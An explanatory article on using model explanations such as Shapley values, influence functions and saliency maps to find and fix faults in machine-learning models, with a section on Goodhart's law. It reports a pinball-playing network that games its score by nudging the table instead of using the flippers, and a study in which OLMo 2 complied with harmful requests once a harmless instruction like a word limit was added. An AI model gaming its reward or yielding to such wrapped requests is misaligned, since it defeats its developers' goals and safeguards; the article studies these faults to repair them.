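# Using model explanations to improve AI models, and the risks of optimising for business metrics

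## What does it mean to improve a model by using its explanations?

An explanation of a machine-learning model is any output that gives a reason for the model's behaviour. It may be a score for each input, a list of training examples that shaped an answer, a pattern inside the network, or a sentence the model writes about its own answer. Two overlapping research fields, explainable AI and interpretability, develop methods for producing explanations. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had an explanation component. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes for explanations today: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, catching faulty reasoning while the system runs, improving the model, and helping people learn. An explanation that serves one purpose can fail another. An inaccurate explanation can still win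 acceptance for a system, but a developer who trusts it will repair the wrong part of the model.

### The model and its test score

A model is a function that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers run it on examples with known answers and compute a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from those answers. They then adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. Afterwards they compute a test score, such as the share of images the model labels correctly, on examples they held back from training.

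The held-back examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so a high test score is good evidence that the model will do well on more data from that collection. It is weaker evidence that the model will do well on data from elsewhere, and it does not show how the model reaches its answers.

### Four kinds of explanation

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by whether they attribute a model's output to the input, the training data or the model's internal parts. Methods of all three kinds use similar techniques. Most change something and measure the effect, follow gradients (how fast the output moves with a small change), or fit a simple linear formula that approximates the model.

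A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. For an image, a developer can compute these scores by covering each patch in turn with a grey square and recording how much the prediction changes. A saliency map shows the scores drawn over the image.

*Influential training examples* are the examples in the training data that most affected a prediction. The direct way to find them is to delete each example in turn, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. This requires one retraining per example, so developers often use an influence function instead, which estimates the change from the gradients and curvature of the loss.

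Other methods read *features from activations*, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives. The first is a probe. For example, a developer collects activations for skin images with and without a band-aid and trains a small linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights define a direction, and the further a new image's activations lie along it, the more likely the image is to contain a band-aid. The second is a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need labels. It represents the activations using a few active features out of many, and people then have to work out what each feature means.

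Finally, a language model can *write a reason* for its own answer. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read, but a fluent reason may not match the computation behind the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related doubt about a newer method, which describes activations in words and checks the description by rebuilding the activations from it. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains the right information, but it doesn't show how the network arrived at that information.

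An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model relies on. Martens and colleagues give the example of an unfaithful explanation that attributes a credit decision to "employment stability" when the model never uses that feature. Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. The reason the system refused someone credit can differ from the reason that person is a poor credit risk.

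### An attribution worked by hand

Suppose a company scores its customers for churn, the risk that they will leave, with this formula:

score = 0.10 + 0.30 × late payments + 0.05 × support calls

The average customer has 0.5 late payments and 1 support call, so the average score is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30. One customer has 2 late payments and 3 calls and scores 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.85. The two scores differ by 0.55, which the attribution has to divide between late payments and support calls.

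A common way to do this is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) describe the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. To calculate the values, one reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

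| Known about the customer | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| 2 late payments | 0.75 |
| 3 support calls | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.85 |

Late payments raise the score from 0.30 to 0.75 if they come first and from 0.40 to 0.85 if they come second, so they contribute 0.45 either way. Support calls contribute 0.10 in both orders, and the two contributions add up to 0.55.

The order makes no difference here because the model is linear and the example treats the features as independent. Aas and colleagues prove that under those two conditions, each contribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which gives 0.30 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.45 and 0.05 × (3 − 1) = 0.10.

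Now suppose customers who pay late also tend to call. Those with 2 late payments make 2 calls on average, and those with 3 calls have 1.5 late payments on average. Knowing only the late payments now gives an expected score of 0.80, and knowing only the calls gives 0.70. The Shapley contributions become 0.325 for late payments and 0.225 for calls, even though the formula and the customer are the same. Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation, assumes independence and would still return 0.45 and 0.10. Aas and colleagues warn that such results can be very wrong when features depend on each other, but whether they are wrong depends partly on the question. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies the independence condition only to the "observational" version of the Shapley value, in which knowing one feature changes the best guess about the others. A developer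 who only wants to know what the formula does with each number can reasonably prefer 0.45 and 0.10.

The exact calculation for a model with *M* features requires evaluating 2^*M* subsets. Aas and colleagues consider this intractable beyond about ten features, so practical tools approximate it.

### The horse classifier

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The horse failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because it relied on cues from the questioner's posture. Machine-learning researchers now use the name for models that give correct answers for the wrong reason.

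The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network and the other a Fisher vector model, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches. The Fisher vector model was clearly worse overall, with a mean average precision of 59.99% against the neural network's 72.12%, but it was almost level on horses, at 80.45% against 81.60%.

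Layer-wise relevance propagation was then used to draw saliency maps for both models. This method starts from the model's output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution, until every pixel has a share. For the neural network, the maps highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector model, they highlighted the lower left corner, where a photographer's source tag appeared. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures in particular often carried a copyright watermark.

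A saliency map on its own is only a hypothesis about the model, so the researchers tested this one. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse.

The tag is a spurious feature because it predicts the answer in this collection but would be missing from most other photographs of horses. The test images came from the same collection, so relying on the tag did not lower the model's test score. The neural network used a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding at the edge of the image, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers missed this when they looked through the network's saliency maps by hand, but found it when they grouped the maps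 automatically by similarity.

### Explaining, diagnosing, changing and checking

The horse study ended with a diagnosis, and some of the same researchers went on to remove such faults. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues either suppress the unwanted signal inside the network or add it to training images of every class, so that it no longer predicts any one class. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) describes the whole procedure as a loop. Developers explain the model's behaviour, diagnose a weakness, change the model and check the result, repeating these steps until they detect no more weaknesses.

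The loop depends most on people during diagnosis. Anders and colleagues note that whether something counts as an artefact or legitimate evidence often depends on domain knowledge and on what one expects of the model. A dermatologist's pen mark on a skin image is hard to classify because it has a medical meaning but doesn't affect whether the lesion is malignant. The loop also ends when nobody detects a fault, so it can stop while faults remain. One inspection had already missed the aeroplane padding.

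In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used explanations to find and fix a flaw in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. A classifier built on CLIP sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. The explanations showed that CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because both pictures had a text logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every test image, accuracy fell to 80.5%. They then removed the internal feature maps that responded most strongly to text. This raised accuracy on the images with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, but on the original images only from 85.0% to 85.2%, so the ordinary test shows little of the benefit.

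*Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed methods for improving models with explanations and concluded that their success varies with the model, the dataset and the explanation method.

### Actionable interpretability

Much research on explanations never leads to any change. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines work as actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. If a team would have deleted a doubtful feature anyway, the explanation that pointed to it does not meet this standard.

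Actionability varies along two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to instructions that someone else could carry out. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action helps. The horse study is concrete about the fault but vague about the remedy, whereas the CLIP repair specifies which layer to change and reports accuracy before and after. Orgad and colleagues do not require every study to meet the standard, since exploratory work often supplies ideas for later methods. They also want comparisons with simpler methods that use no explanations.

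### Three things that can improve

"Better" can refer to the test score, to behaviour under distribution shift, or to a business metric.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. The shift can be small, and can even look like an improvement. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector of manufacturing defects that relied on fine-grained noise in the images. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths that noise away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input brought performance back to about its original level. The original test score did not reveal the problem. Removing a spurious feature may even lower the test score, because the feature does help within the test collection.

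A business metric is a number that an organisation wants to move, such as bookings, renewals or time spent. Companies usually measure changes in it with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. *High Precision Audience Expansion via Extreme Classification in a Two-Sided Marketplace* (2026) describes such a test at Airbnb, for a model that decides which map areas to search for a guest. Airbnb's engineers chose the model on past data and then ran the A/B test. Precision in locating the homes that guests went on to book rose by 11.01%, while the number of guests with an uncancelled booking rose by 0.17%. The smaller gain may well be worth having on a large platform, but nobody could have predicted it from the precision figure. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), which summarises Booking.com's experience with about 150 models, also lists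 the difference between model performance and business performance among its main points. Similarly, a more accurate prediction of which customers will leave helps to keep them only if someone acts on it and the action works.

All these numbers are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome people want. Proxies are unavoidable, but they tend to become unreliable when people optimise for them. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law began as an observation about monetary policy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts how central banks targeted a measure that had tracked inflation, and in most cases the relationship broke down once they did. Machine learning is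 especially prone to this problem because training consists of optimising a measure as far as possible.

A proxy equals the true goal plus some discrepancy, so selecting strongly for a high proxy favours both cases where the goal is high and cases where the discrepancy is large. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimising the proxy does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Their proof assumed that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and found that, when extreme values of both are rare, dependence does not change the nature of the effect.

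Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network trained to play a pinball video game, which scored far above human level. Saliency maps showed that the network ignored the flippers. Recorded games showed that it didn't need them because it nudged the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, whereas a real pinball machine would have registered a tilt after a few such nudges.

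Business metrics can fail in the same way. A company's renewals may rise because the product has become more useful or because cancelling has become harder.

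## How do developers use explanations to change data and features?

The engineers who built a model are usually the main readers of its explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools but hoped they would show where a model performed badly, which features to drop or add, and what further data to gather. One wondered whether 5 features might work as well as 60.

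The other thirty or so described how organisations had already deployed explanations. Feature attributions were the most common kind, usually Shapley values. Engineers mostly used them before release to check whether the model relied on the features a human expert would use. Some executives also promoted explainability to meet their organisation's AI principles, and it sometimes became a formality.

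One company in the study detected drivers' facial expressions from video. Its saliency maps showed that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers limited such problems by training a separate model for each sign of drowsiness that experts considered important, such as closed eyes or yawning, and combining the outputs in a simple model. They could check the maps for one video, but found no useful way to combine maps from 100 million frames.

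Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* No organisation explicitly reported using explanation algorithms, although one interviewee thought the engineers there "probably use everything". Teams mostly debugged their recommender systems by hand, for example by checking what the system recommended to a few users. Three organisations had dashboards that showed editors how the recommender behaved. Interviewees who liked the idea of explanations said other work came first, such as improving the current recommender or repairing the data infrastructure.

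People can misread these tools. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked six data scientists about common problems in their work and then built six such problems into a task based on US census data. Eleven other data scientists each used one of two tools to explore the data and a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. One tool was the SHAP package, which approximates Shapley values. The other displayed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the model directly from the curves.

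On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were duplicate labels, and three noticed that two features held the same information about education. The researchers had also changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38. Four participants identified the problem, while another said of the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

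A survey of 197 data scientists followed. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Few people in any group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Everyone in both studies had an explanation, so the results show how people misread these tools. Only controlled comparisons can show whether people do better with them than without.

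### Dropping and adding features

To choose features by attribution, developers give each feature one score for the whole model, usually by averaging the absolute values of its Shapley values over many predictions. They then retrain the model on the features with the highest scores, whether or not those features cause the outcome.

This method can go wrong when features are correlated. The churn formula in the worked example gives late payments a weight of 0.30. Suppose the database stores late payments twice, in identical columns A and B. The model can then split the 0.30 between the columns in any way without changing its predictions. The table shows the contributions for the customer with 2 late payments and 3 support calls, calculated as if the columns were independent.

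| What the model learns | Column A | Column B | Support calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 × A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 × A + 0.15 × B | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 × A − 0.20 × B | 0.75 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

Suppose the developer keeps the two features with the largest contributions. In the first row, these are late payments and support calls. In the other two rows, they are the two copies of late payments, so the developer drops support calls and loses real information.

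Both patterns occur in practice. *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025) describes a model that predicts an electronic property of materials. Two of its features were strongly correlated and had very high importance scores, but their contributions had opposite signs. *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (2022) uses a test dataset with three groups of correlated features. The three features with the highest Shapley values all came from the same group, and features unrelated to the rest ranked low.

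Developers can handle correlated features in several ways. The 2022 method skips any feature that shares too much information with those it has already chosen. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) starts from the 25 features with the highest SHAP scores and removes the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair until 20 remain. It keeps all of the original top ten, because removing any of them often made the model worse. *GRASP* (2026), a method for patient data, averages the scores within groups of features and then trains a model with a lighter penalty on the higher-scoring groups, so that correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. With all three methods, someone has to decide how much correlation is too much or which features belong together.

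It is also unclear whether Shapley values select better features than measures that need less computation. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares them in symbolic regression, where a search procedure builds new features out of the original ones. SHAP and the model's own coefficients tied in the vast majority of comparisons, and the coefficients took less computation. A third measure removes each feature, refits the model and records how much accuracy falls. It requires one refit per feature and can also mislead when features are correlated. In the churn example, removing either copy of late payments doesn't reduce accuracy because the other copy replaces it, so both score zero. A developer who dropped both would lose the model's strongest predictor. The paper's comparison covers only one narrow kind of model, and a deep neural network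 has no simple list of coefficients to use instead.

Developers can also add attributions to a model as extra inputs. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues tried this in *SHAP-based explanations to improve classification systems* (2023), using an image classifier that scored 97.15% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes and 10,000 test images. They computed a SHAP explanation for each image and trained a new final layer on the image and the explanation together. Accuracy rose to 98.64% when they explained the score of the correct class, but such an explanation can reveal the correct class, which is unknown in real use. When they instead explained the class with the model's highest score, accuracy was 97.06%. Averaging the explanations over all classes, weighted by the model's scores, gave 97.21%, or six more correct images than the original model.

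### Explaining large errors and collecting data

Before collecting more data, a developer needs to know which cases the model gets wrong and what they have in common. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, studied this with Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer that wanted to forecast monthly sales from 45 features of each store. The model was accurate overall, but about 4% of its forecasts had large errors, defined as errors more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the third quartile of all errors.

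They first tried LIME, a common attribution method that explains how a model reached one prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. LIME showed that the model used much the same features whether a forecast was good or bad. Advertising costs, for example, were among the top five features in 18.8% of large errors and 18.7% of ordinary forecasts.

Lucic and colleagues looked for unusual feature values. For each large error, their method takes the five features LIME ranks highest and replaces their values, one at a time, with random values from the normal range. It runs the model on each altered version and keeps those whose forecast is close enough to the real sales figure. From these it calculates a reasonable range for each feature. In one example, a store had a headcount of 226, while the reasonable range was 95 to 153.

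All five features were outside their ranges in 48% of the large errors, compared with 24% of the ordinary forecasts. Unusual values are a useful warning sign, though about half the large errors lacked this pattern. The method also needs the real sales figure, so it can only explain errors afterwards. Staff and researchers who saw these explanations said they understood the errors better, but they did not trust the model more. Lucic and colleagues did not use the explanations to improve the model. Developers could next collect more data on unusually large stores, or have the model decline to forecast for them.

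### How an influence function finds harmful examples

Unusual feature values describe the case that went wrong. To find the training examples behind the error, developers can use an influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from statistics. It estimates how the loss on a test case *t* would change if one training example *z* had slightly more weight:

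influence(*z*, *t*) = −∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

The rightmost term, ∇L(*z*), is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which measures how strongly and in which direction the example pulls on the parameters. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into a movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions where the average loss curves less. ∇L(*t*) then converts this movement into a change in the loss on the test case. Removing one of *n* examples reduces its weight by 1/*n*, so it changes the test loss by about −influence/*n*.

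For example, suppose a very simple model predicts the same delivery time for every order, the average of ten past orders. Nine of them average 20 minutes and the tenth took 30, so the model predicts 21. The loss is half the squared error. If a new order takes 11 minutes, the error is 10 minutes and the loss is ½ × 10² = 50.

The gradient on the new order is 21 − 11 = 10, the gradient on the tenth past order is 21 − 30 = −9, and the curvature is 1. The influence is −(10 × 1 × −9) = 90, so removing the tenth order should change the loss by −90/10 = −9. Retraining without it gives a prediction of 20 and a loss of ½ × 9² = 40.5, a change of −9.5. The estimate is slightly off because the formula assumes a very small change in the order's weight.

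With this formula, a positive influence means the example is harmful. Some researchers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction.

Calculating and inverting H takes too much computation for a model with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient directly. They do this once per test case and reuse the result for every training example.

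Developers can look for wrong labels by calculating each example's influence on its own loss. In a spam dataset, a mislabelled email tends to score high because the other emails pull the model towards the correct label and only the email itself pulls towards the wrong one. Removing it would therefore make its own loss rise sharply. In a test on 4,147 training emails, 10% of the labels were flipped at random, and a simulated person checked the emails in order of influence and corrected any wrong labels. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest loss, or checking at random. Random flips are fairly easy to find. If annotators all made the same mistake, the mislabelled emails would pull the model towards the same wrong label and be harder to find.

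Influence functions can also show where data is missing. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They deliberately removed 20 of the 24 children under ten, and three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked children. But for one misjudged child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. It is more sensible to collect data on more children than to delete these four, which would leave no children in the training data.

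The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which is usually untrue of neural networks. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a network that had not finished training, but that network had only 2,616 parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises later criticism. The usual mathematical repairs make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing an example, and that effect itself varies between training runs. Scores for single examples can also miss the effects of groups.

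In Bhatt and colleagues' study, over half the organisations with deployed explanations favoured influence functions for finding influential examples. Only one had deployed them, in an insurance application meant to find past drivers similar to a given customer. The calculation was too slow, and it kept returning the same outliers, drivers so unusual that they influenced the prediction for everyone.

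### Choosing demonstrations for a robot

Robots often learn by imitating human demonstrations, and some successful demonstrations teach bad habits. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) use influence functions to find these demonstrations. They train the robot on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task 25 to 100 times and record each attempt as a success (+1) or failure (−1). They then estimate how much each demonstration influenced the robot's actions in each attempt and add up these influences, weighted by the result. A demonstration that mostly encouraged actions in failed attempts gets a low total, and the developer removes it. Developers can also rank new demonstrations by the same total to decide which to add.

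The experiments compared CUPID with random selection and three other methods. DemInf selects demonstrations that are varied and predictable, Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to separate successful from failed attempts, and Success Similarity selects demonstrations that resemble successes. The experiments also included an "oracle" that selected demonstrations using hidden labels, such as their true quality. On three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each, DemInf selected the demonstrations with the best human quality ratings, but robots trained on CUPID's selection did as well as or better than those trained on DemInf's.

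Orgad and colleagues cite CUPID as an example of influence functions achieving leading results with 33% of the original data. The 33% figure comes from one simulated task, in which two robot arms work together, and from a variant of CUPID that combines the influence score with a measure of demonstration quality. On another simulated task, about 15% of the data was enough. On the third, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse.

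The results on a real robot are more informative about spurious features. In one task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally when the background was white. Removing the demonstrations that CUPID ranked lowest raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background. In a second task, the robot had learned only to slide a bin into place, which failed every time after the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin. After curation, the robot picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

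The variant with the quality measure helped little on these two tasks because it treated the more varied, and more reliable, movements as poor demonstrations. Each real-robot figure comes from 25 attempts, so 44% and 84% are 11 and 21 successes. Calculating the influences takes about as much computation as training the robot, and the developer still has to decide how many demonstrations to remove.

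### Choosing training data for language models

Language models train on far more text than anyone could read, so automatic selection is attractive, but influence functions require a lot of computation at that scale. Recent methods reduce the computation by approximating further. *BLISS* (2025) trains a model to predict the influence of each piece of text, then trains the language model on the top 20%. *TiKMiX* (2025) calculates one influence for each domain, a large category of text, and changes the proportions of the domains in the training data. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), which looks at models for computer code, warns that selecting only the most influential text can make the data less diverse and so harm the model on new inputs.

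*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at everything, and in some applications a simpler baseline without attribution, such as a language model used as a classifier, did as well or better. In the toxicity test, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Their performance fell substantially when the harmless examples included refusals of toxic requests, which look similar to unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would then also delete some of the safety training.

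Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential examples contain what the model learned from them. They removed every training sentence with a particular grammatical construction, or every sentence supporting a particular fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They took the cases that only the original model got right and checked whether the removed sentences had high influence scores for that model. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or the fact. The models were small and were trained on at most 5.6 billion words and word pieces. In earlier studies that the paper reviews, ordinary keyword search was better than attribution methods at finding training texts that support a fact.

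The loss function may be part of the problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution gets worse when training data contain repetition and misleading near-matches, as real data do. It also notes that the standard loss has almost no gradient on words the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.99, the gradient shrinks to about a hundredth of its full size, so the words that carry a well-learned fact have little effect on the attribution score. Replacing the loss with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), removes this shrinkage and makes the score depend more on the relevant words.

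Even accurate attribution only shows which examples have already influenced a model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the most influential examples are not necessarily the best ones to show the model next, and that attribution should have to outperform other selection criteria given the same resources.

The case for attribution is stronger in the later training stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer. This stage uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20–40% of such data is noisy, and uses influence functions to filter out bad pairs.

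In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found such a fault in OLMo 2, an open language model. The model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Standard safety tests missed this because they present the harmful request alone.

To trace the cause, Xiao and Aranguri used activations instead of gradients. For 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, they subtracted the activations for the model's earlier refusal from those for its later compliance, then averaged the differences to get a direction for the behaviour. They calculated a similar difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. Another language model had graded the answers, and in some of the pairs linked to the behaviour it had rated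 a harmful answer above a refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and retrained the model. Deleting these pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced them by 78%. Both worked better than a gradient-based method and than asking a language model to judge each pair. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the alternatives. They examined only this behaviour in depth because every test required a full retraining run.

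## How can explanations be built into training?

Removing bad examples changes what a model learns from, but the loss still depends only on the model's answers. If a spurious feature predicts the answer in the remaining examples, the model can keep using it. Developers can also include the explanation in the loss, so that the loss rises when the model relies on something it should ignore.

### Penalising reliance on marked inputs

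Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave this idea a form that much later work builds on. An expert marks the parts of each training input that should not affect the answer. The explanation is the input gradient, which measures how fast the model's output moves when one input feature changes slightly. Training pushes this gradient towards zero in the marked places. The full loss is:

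loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* numbers the training examples, *k* the classes and *j* the input features. In the first term, yₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. This term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which falls as the model gives the correct class a higher probability.

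The second term is new. In it, Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert has marked feature *j* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the sum of the log-probabilities over the classes changes when the feature's value, xₙⱼ, changes slightly. The third term is an ordinary penalty on large parameters θᵢ. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

The method shrinks gradients for irrelevant features but does not enlarge them for relevant ones, because a confident model often has small gradients even for the features it should use. Ross and colleagues also chose a penalty over deleting the inputs an expert had marked as irrelevant, since those marks may be imprecise.

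A simplified version of the horse photographs shows the effect. Feature 1 (x₁) is +1 if a picture contains a horse shape and −1 if not. Feature 2 (x₂) is +1 if the picture has a source tag and −1 if not. Suppose every horse picture in the training data has a tag and no other picture does. The model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives "horse" the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The two features always agree in training, so the cross-entropy depends only on the sum of the weights. The expert marks the tag as irrelevant. For this model, the derivative in the second term is w₂(1 − 2p). If the weights add up to 3, p is 0.953 or 0.047 on every training picture, and the penalty per picture is 0.82 × w₂² before multiplying by λ₁.

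| Shape weight | Tag weight | Cross-entropy per picture | Sum of squared weights | Penalty on the tag | Probability of "horse" for a tagged car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.049 | 5 | 3.28 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.049 | 4.5 | 1.84 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 9 | 0 | 5% |

All three models fit the training data equally well. The ordinary penalty on large parameters is lowest for the even split, so it encourages some use of the tag. The penalty on the tag is lowest for the model that doesn't use it.

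### Experiments with planted clues

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which a small neural network reached 96% test accuracy. Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, while test accuracy fell to 55%. When they marked the squares and penalised the gradients there, test accuracy returned to its level on the original digits.

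In a second experiment, they attached four flower measurements to medical records of breast tumours, so that either set of numbers predicted the label. Without the penalty, average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. With the penalty, removing them barely changed accuracy.

The number of marked images needed depends on how training uses them. In a set of tiny coloured images, two rules separated the classes equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. On its own, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising it for relying on the corners made it learn the other rule, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

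λ₁ is harder to choose than most settings. Developers usually pick the value that scores best on held-back validation data, but if those data contain the same clue, a model that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are of similar size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ left the model no more accurate than guessing.

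They also tried the method without an expert. After training a model, they marked the inputs with the largest gradients, trained a second model that had to avoid them, and repeated the process. A person can then choose among models that work for different reasons. On the digits, the second model already recovered the lost accuracy, although a later one used the grey squares again in some cases.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew exactly which inputs to mark. Marking a feature also only discourages the model from using it and cannot correct the direction of its effect. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because patients with asthma had received better care. Asthma actually raises the risk, so a model that ignored it would still be wrong.

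### Letting people correct explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, a person responds to a model's faults as they appear. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The system picks an unlabelled example, often one the model is uncertain about, and shows the model's prediction with an explanation. The person supplies the right label and can also correct the explanation. In the paper's example, a model calls a husky a wolf because of the snow behind it, and the person labels the picture as a husky and marks the snow as irrelevant.

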